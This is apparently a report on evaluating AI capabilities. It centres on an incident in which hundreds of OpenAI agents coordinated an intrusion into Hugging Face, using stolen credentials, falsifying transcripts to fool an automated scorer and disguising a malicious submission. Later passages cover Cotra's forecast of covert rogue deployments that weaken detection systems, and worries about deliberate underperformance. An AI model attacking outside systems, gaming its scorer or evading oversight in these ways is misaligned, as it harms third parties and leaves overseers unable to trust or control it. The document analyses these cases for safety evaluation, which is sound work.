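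Most of the concealment had the same purpose. When agents discussed falsifying their transcripts, the aim was to fool the automated scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. Exceptions included an agent that wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious submission to Hugging Face.

Agents sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. The same agent had already found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

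It is harder to say how far each agent was pursuing an aim of its own. Agents accepted assignments from each other and may have treated them as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not authorise harm to outside systems. Another agent replied "GO" and gave it six minutes. OpenAI lists four causes: the agents' tendency to adopt each other's goals, cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, and unauthorised communication. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

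Overreach fits this case better than the other explanations in the previous section. The agents knowingly exceeded their task to get a passing score, and many also wanted to help other agents do the same. The investigators recorded no motive to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. We can't infer from the share of agents that joined how often these models would attack a company during ordinary work, because most of the agents on the board had tasks that no model had solved, they were running without the usual safeguards, and they could see hundreds of others taking part.

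### How a false belief contributed to the attack

In this case, the agents' central mistake gave them a reason to do harm, whereas the everyday argument assumes that an agent's mistakes get in the way of the harm it might do. The agents were like a student who has the right answer to an exam question but breaks into the teacher's office because he wrongly believes that the teacher will also check his working. The student may be good at breaking in, but he wouldn't have done it if he had known that the teacher would mark only the answer.

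A simple calculation shows how the belief could have this effect. Suppose an agent has the correct flag but thinks there is a 95% chance that a strict scorer will reject it. Submitting the flag then seems to have a 5% chance of success, so an elaborate plan with a 10% chance of fooling the scorer looks twice as good, even though submitting the flag would have worked every time.

The belief also made agents more willing to take risks for the group. Some experiments were likely to ruin an agent's own chance of passing. An agent that considered itself poisoned thought it had little left to lose, and others used this to recruit volunteers. One such agent still had a very large budget when the others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It agreed, reasoning that its chance of passing might already be close to zero.

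Nobody has tested this explanation by rerunning the agents with accurate information about the scorer, and the false belief was certainly not the only cause. Agents had behaved similarly without that belief. OpenAI reports that in May, an agent tried to break through its internet restrictions when a spreadsheet task depended on links it could not open. Another agent used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. Telling the agents how the scorer worked would probably have removed the main reason for the July attack, but not their willingness to break rules when a task seemed impossible.

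An evaluator who finds an error needs to ask what the error is about. A mistake about how to get into a server makes a break-in less likely, but a mistaken belief that the agent needs to get in makes one more likely, and greater skill then makes the consequences worse.

### Cotra's revised view and its critics

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later wrote in a personal essay that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' involvement before she began investigating, but she had misunderstood what they had done.

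| | What Cotra expected | What she found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents that had escaped separately, or helpers launched by one agent | About 1,200 separate agents in contact, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Communication | Occasional notes, or a garbled report of something ordinary | Several active channels, including one with over 70,000 messages and files |
| Aim | To steal the answers | To learn how to fool the scorer, since they already had a way to produce the answers |
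| Concealment | Nothing sophisticated, judging by earlier incidents | Organised work on falsifying transcripts |

She was also surprised by how willingly agents risked their own tasks to help the others. Early press coverage made the same mistake as Cotra about the agents' aim. The Decoder, for example, reported that they wanted to steal test solutions. Stealing answers and studying a scorer can both involve searching the same company's private data, so no one could tell from the intrusion alone which the agents were trying to do.

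Cotra concluded that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with known cases of cheating from six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company. Such a deployment could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and gradually take control of the company. She points out that the July agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, and thinks they could easily have hidden if that had been their focus.

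One unconvinced reader asked how a takeover would happen, since most of the routes people usually suggest, such as advanced nanotechnology or a sudden robot coup, seem unlikely to be available within six months. A second replied that Cotra's six-month forecast was about a rogue deployment, which would be only the first step. A third doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description. In this reader's view, the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

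Others blamed the test, ExploitGym. Agents in it are told to hack and warned that other approaches will fail, and many of them are given impossible tasks. One critic called for OpenAI to stop using it. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not assess this claim, though they think the missing cyber safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

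These objections weaken the forecast more than they weaken the finding. There is no agreed scale for measuring progress toward takeover as a percentage, and a single jump in six months is a poor basis for predicting the next. Cotra's claim that the agents could easily have been stealthier is also untested, and METR found in earlier work that agents were clumsy when they tried to act covertly. But the third reader's simpler explanation is not very reassuring, because a model is dangerous even without a larger ambition if it will attack an outside company just to pass a test.

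### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues saw almost nothing from before 7 July. The scope excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

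After the incident, OpenAI blocked access to the internal model responsible for most of the activity and said that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model under changed conditions, and their conclusions about motive depend heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

There was also far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, analyse the transcripts. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

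OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say the report notes any omission that is important to their conclusions. They also admit that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Some critics said that work done on these terms shouldn't be called independent. But OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data when they found gaps. The investigators estimate that their final set of transcripts covers slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week.

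### Two cases with different possible explanations

Britain's AISI recorded unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%). Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

The breaches alone, however many there were, do not establish what the models believed about their setting. If a test's instructions describe a practice network but its software allows access to the real internet, a model may attack a real company believing that the company is part of the exercise. It would then be following its instructions as it understood them, and correcting the configuration might be enough to prevent another breach. But a model in the same faulty test might notice that its target was real and carry on. That would be much closer to the Hugging Face case, where agents recognised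 that they were attacking an outside company.

The transcripts might show which of these happened. An evaluator could also rerun the models in a sealed copy of the network, with instructions that list the practice machines and state that all others belong to real organisations.

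## Stating what the evidence supports

### Three verdicts

After the last run, the evaluator has to write a sentence that other people will repeat without the details. That sentence should give one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When the evidence supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shown able | The agent succeeded more often than luck would explain | It completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs |
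| Not shown unable | The agent never succeeded, but a capable agent might also have failed this test | It failed four runs on a small budget, with one scaffold |
| Unable under stated conditions | The agent failed a test that a capable agent would very probably have passed | It failed 100 runs after thorough elicitation |

If an agent never succeeds at a task, that shows it is unable only if the test was good enough. A ridiculous answer that someone posts online does not show that the agent is unable, and neither do most first attempts at a test.

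Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that even success on a test shows only the minimum a system can do. People who design safeguards therefore know they must guard against more than the test showed, but not how much more.

### Writing an inability claim

"AI cannot break into a company's network" is a careless claim. "AI" includes every model, "cannot" includes every tool, budget and number of attempts, and company networks range from a corner shop's to a bank's. No test could support all that, and the Hugging Face intrusion has already refuted it. A careful claim about an invented Model M might read:

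> Model M, version 2.1, failed to take over the main server of a 12-machine practice network in 100 independent attempts, which puts the 95% upper bound on its success rate at 3%. In each attempt, the model had a command line and a code interpreter but no internet access, and could use up to 20 million tokens. The developer had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. We tried three scaffolds and fixed every spurious failure we found in 60 practice runs on other networks. We ran the test from 7 to 25 September 2026. One success under these conditions would show that the model can sometimes do the task. Seven or more in a new set of 100 would be strong evidence that its success rate is above 3%. The claim does not cover later versions or retrained copies.

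The bound comes from the formula for zero successes. Whether 3% is low enough depends on the harm and on how many attempts someone could make, so the evaluator should decide before the test what rate would be too high.

The claim has to mention safeguards because a model's name may not show what the evaluator tested. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026). Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable refuses to attack a network, that doesn't show that Mythos would fail at it.

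Model M's evaluators said in advance what result would prove their claim wrong, so that they could not keep defending it regardless of the evidence. Someone who says "AI cannot really hack" without naming such a result can dismiss each new break-in as not real hacking.

### What academic studies leave out

Published research rarely comes close to this standard. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 papers they found, 18,574 tested named models on practical tasks and reported numerical results. The subjects included medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts, and the full text of the 4,766 papers they could obtain in full.

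One study measured how outdated the models tested in a set of papers were, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. It compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

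Most papers also left out details that a reader would need to interpret a failure.

| Detail | Share of full texts that gave it |
|---|---|
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on, for models that have one | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

Such settings can have a large combined effect. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine independent settings each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, the model keeps only 39% of its original performance.

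An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and such conclusions became more common over the period. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper reports this as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The results may be sound, but a doctor who reads the headline cannot tell that they concern one small model in its weakest set-up.

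The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers give the date of their tests. When the date was missing, the researchers usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowered it to 3.83. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored. The researchers also counted "ChatGPT" without a version number as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which probably makes some papers look more outdated than they were.

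The estimate for general conclusions depends on a comparison with 231 papers that two people had labelled. They sometimes disagreed, and using only one person's labels would have given an estimate of 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person. The search also missed many relevant papers, perhaps 40% in the two subject areas where the researchers checked.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They point out that testing an older model doesn't by itself make a study's conclusion wrong. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to test more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no such pattern. The audit is therefore good evidence that readers often can't tell which system failed, but it provides no evidence that pessimistic papers are usually wrong.

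### Why inability claims expire

A statement that Model M failed in September 2026 will always be true, but with each release it becomes weaker evidence that current models would fail too. Many papers are out of date when they appear, because studies take months to publish and the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year on Epoch's index over the period of the audit.

New evidence can also overturn a claim about the same model. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 benchmark of a common type of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. The claim "GPT-4 Turbo can exploit few of these flaws" would have been false even before the second test unless it named the original scaffold.

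Definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean quite the same thing before and after that date.

A better scaffold or a larger budget can overturn a finding that a model can't do a task, but not a finding that it can. A claim of inability therefore needs a date for a new test and a list of events that should prompt an earlier one, such as a new model version or a much better scaffold.

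### How developers decide under doubt

AI companies often have to act before they know which verdict is right. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI sometimes applies the rules for a capability level without having established that a model has reached it. In February 2026, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with the High safeguards for cybersecurity, and described the safeguards in the system card as a precaution. OpenAI says it "treats" such a model as High, committing itself to the safeguards without claiming to have shown that the model is that capable.

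In a more serious case, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The verdict on Astra was therefore "not shown unable". OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent.

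OpenAI's wording became firmer as evidence came in. On 18 August, it wrote of "preliminary evidence" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

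Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The early caution turned out to be justified, but one case can't show whether OpenAI is generally too cautious or not cautious enough.

Anthropic rates models separately on the risk that they could help make known chemical and biological weapons (the CB-1 threshold) and new ones (CB-2). In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, partly because of its errors. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

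Like METR's argument about rogue deployments, this one relies on weaknesses in skills that the harm requires. *Review of the CB risk determination* lists poor strategic judgment, a lack of expert-level ideas and badly calibrated technical advice among Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. The reviewers, who used only public evidence, agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2. But they noted that the finding may have depended on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They also estimated that, on one automated test, people had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Anthropic had not reported any outside check of the finding.

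The verdict on Opus 5.5 relies partly on its similarity to Mythos 5.1, so weaknesses in the assessment of Mythos 5.1 carry over. Anthropic had used the same kind of comparison for Claude Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this made sense, but complained in *Claude Opus 5* that models had become too good for the tests of autonomy, which left Anthropic relying on impressions.

Despite the negative finding, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* again reports a CB-1 rating for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the protections used for Opus 5.

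### When precaution is worth its cost

Whether to take a precaution depends on its cost as well as on the probability of harm. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability and that the model or one of its users causes the harm with it. If a precaution costs c and fully prevents a harm of size H, it is worth taking when

p × H > c, or p > c / H

If the precaution costs 1 unit and the harm would cost 50, the precaution pays when p is above 2%.

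Even strong evidence of inability may leave the probability of harm, p, above that threshold. In the earlier Bayes example, a model that failed a required step after thorough elicitation still had a 2.3% chance of being capable. If every capable model would cause the harm, p would be 2.3% and the precaution would still be worth taking. If only half of them would, p would be about 1.2% and the precaution would not be worth taking.

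Few precautions work perfectly. If this one prevented the harm only half the time, p would have to exceed 4%.

Estimating how likely a capability is to be used can be as hard as estimating the capability itself. OpenAI put its models in a simulation of the test that had led to the Hugging Face intrusion, with the hardest tasks and with targets they were not supposed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would try. The result also covers only what the model does on its own, and a criminal could direct it to attack.

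### The objection that caution has no limit

If the harm is large enough, the rule seems to justify any precaution. With a harm of 50 million units, a precaution that costs 1 unit would be justified at a probability of one in 50 million. An evaluator would need about 150 million failed runs to get the upper bound that low, so no realistic test could show that the precaution was unnecessary.

Part of the answer is that the rule also weighs the harm done by precautions, which can be serious. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would stop some organisations from finding and fixing their own security flaws. If attackers exploit a flaw that Astra would have found, that loss is part of the harm done by the precaution. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026)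 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also argued against keeping powerful models to "a chosen few".

A stricter precaution also has to be better than milder ones, not just better than nothing. Suppose monitoring costs 1 unit and prevents 60% of a harm of 50 units, while withholding the model costs 10 and prevents 95%. At a probability of 30%, monitoring prevents 9 units of harm on average, for a net gain of 8, while withholding prevents 14.25, for a net gain of 4.25. Withholding is better only when the probability exceeds about 51%.

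Companies sometimes loosen precautions that are too restrictive. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work, but kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, but called this temporary while it worked to reduce false alarms.

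These replies work when people can reasonably estimate the harm and its probability. They don't help much with an enormous harm whose probability is a guess, because the guess then determines the answer. People can also abuse the rule in the opposite direction, by estimating p and H too low. A company has a reason to do this because its precautions cause it delays and lost sales, while other people would suffer most of the harm. That is a good argument for letting outsiders check the estimates.

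### Users with more resources than the evaluator

An evaluator can rule out misuse only if they are better than the attackers at getting a model to do dangerous work. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments, whose abilities are partly secret. Governments may also need the model less, since they can already do much of the work themselves, unless it offers something new or makes attacks far cheaper.

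Developers can give evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the chance to retrain it for the dangerous task. If the model still fails, that is much better evidence that it can't do the task. But evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or the developer publishes them. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model, and take as long as they like.

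Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that no amount of testing can establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody can tell when elicitation is complete. This is consistent with the 3% bound for Model M, which applies only to the tools, budget and scaffolds that its evaluators used. But it casts doubt on inferring from that bound that "a capable model would have failed only 5% of the time", the figure that made the evidence so strong in the Bayes example. The 5% is a judgment about the evaluators' skill, and it should be higher when the feared user is a government than when it is a lone amateur. A model acting on its own might also use abilities that its evaluators never found, or might have underperformed deliberately.

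A model can fall below a threshold and still be dangerous when experts use it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but the system card *Claude Fable 5* called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
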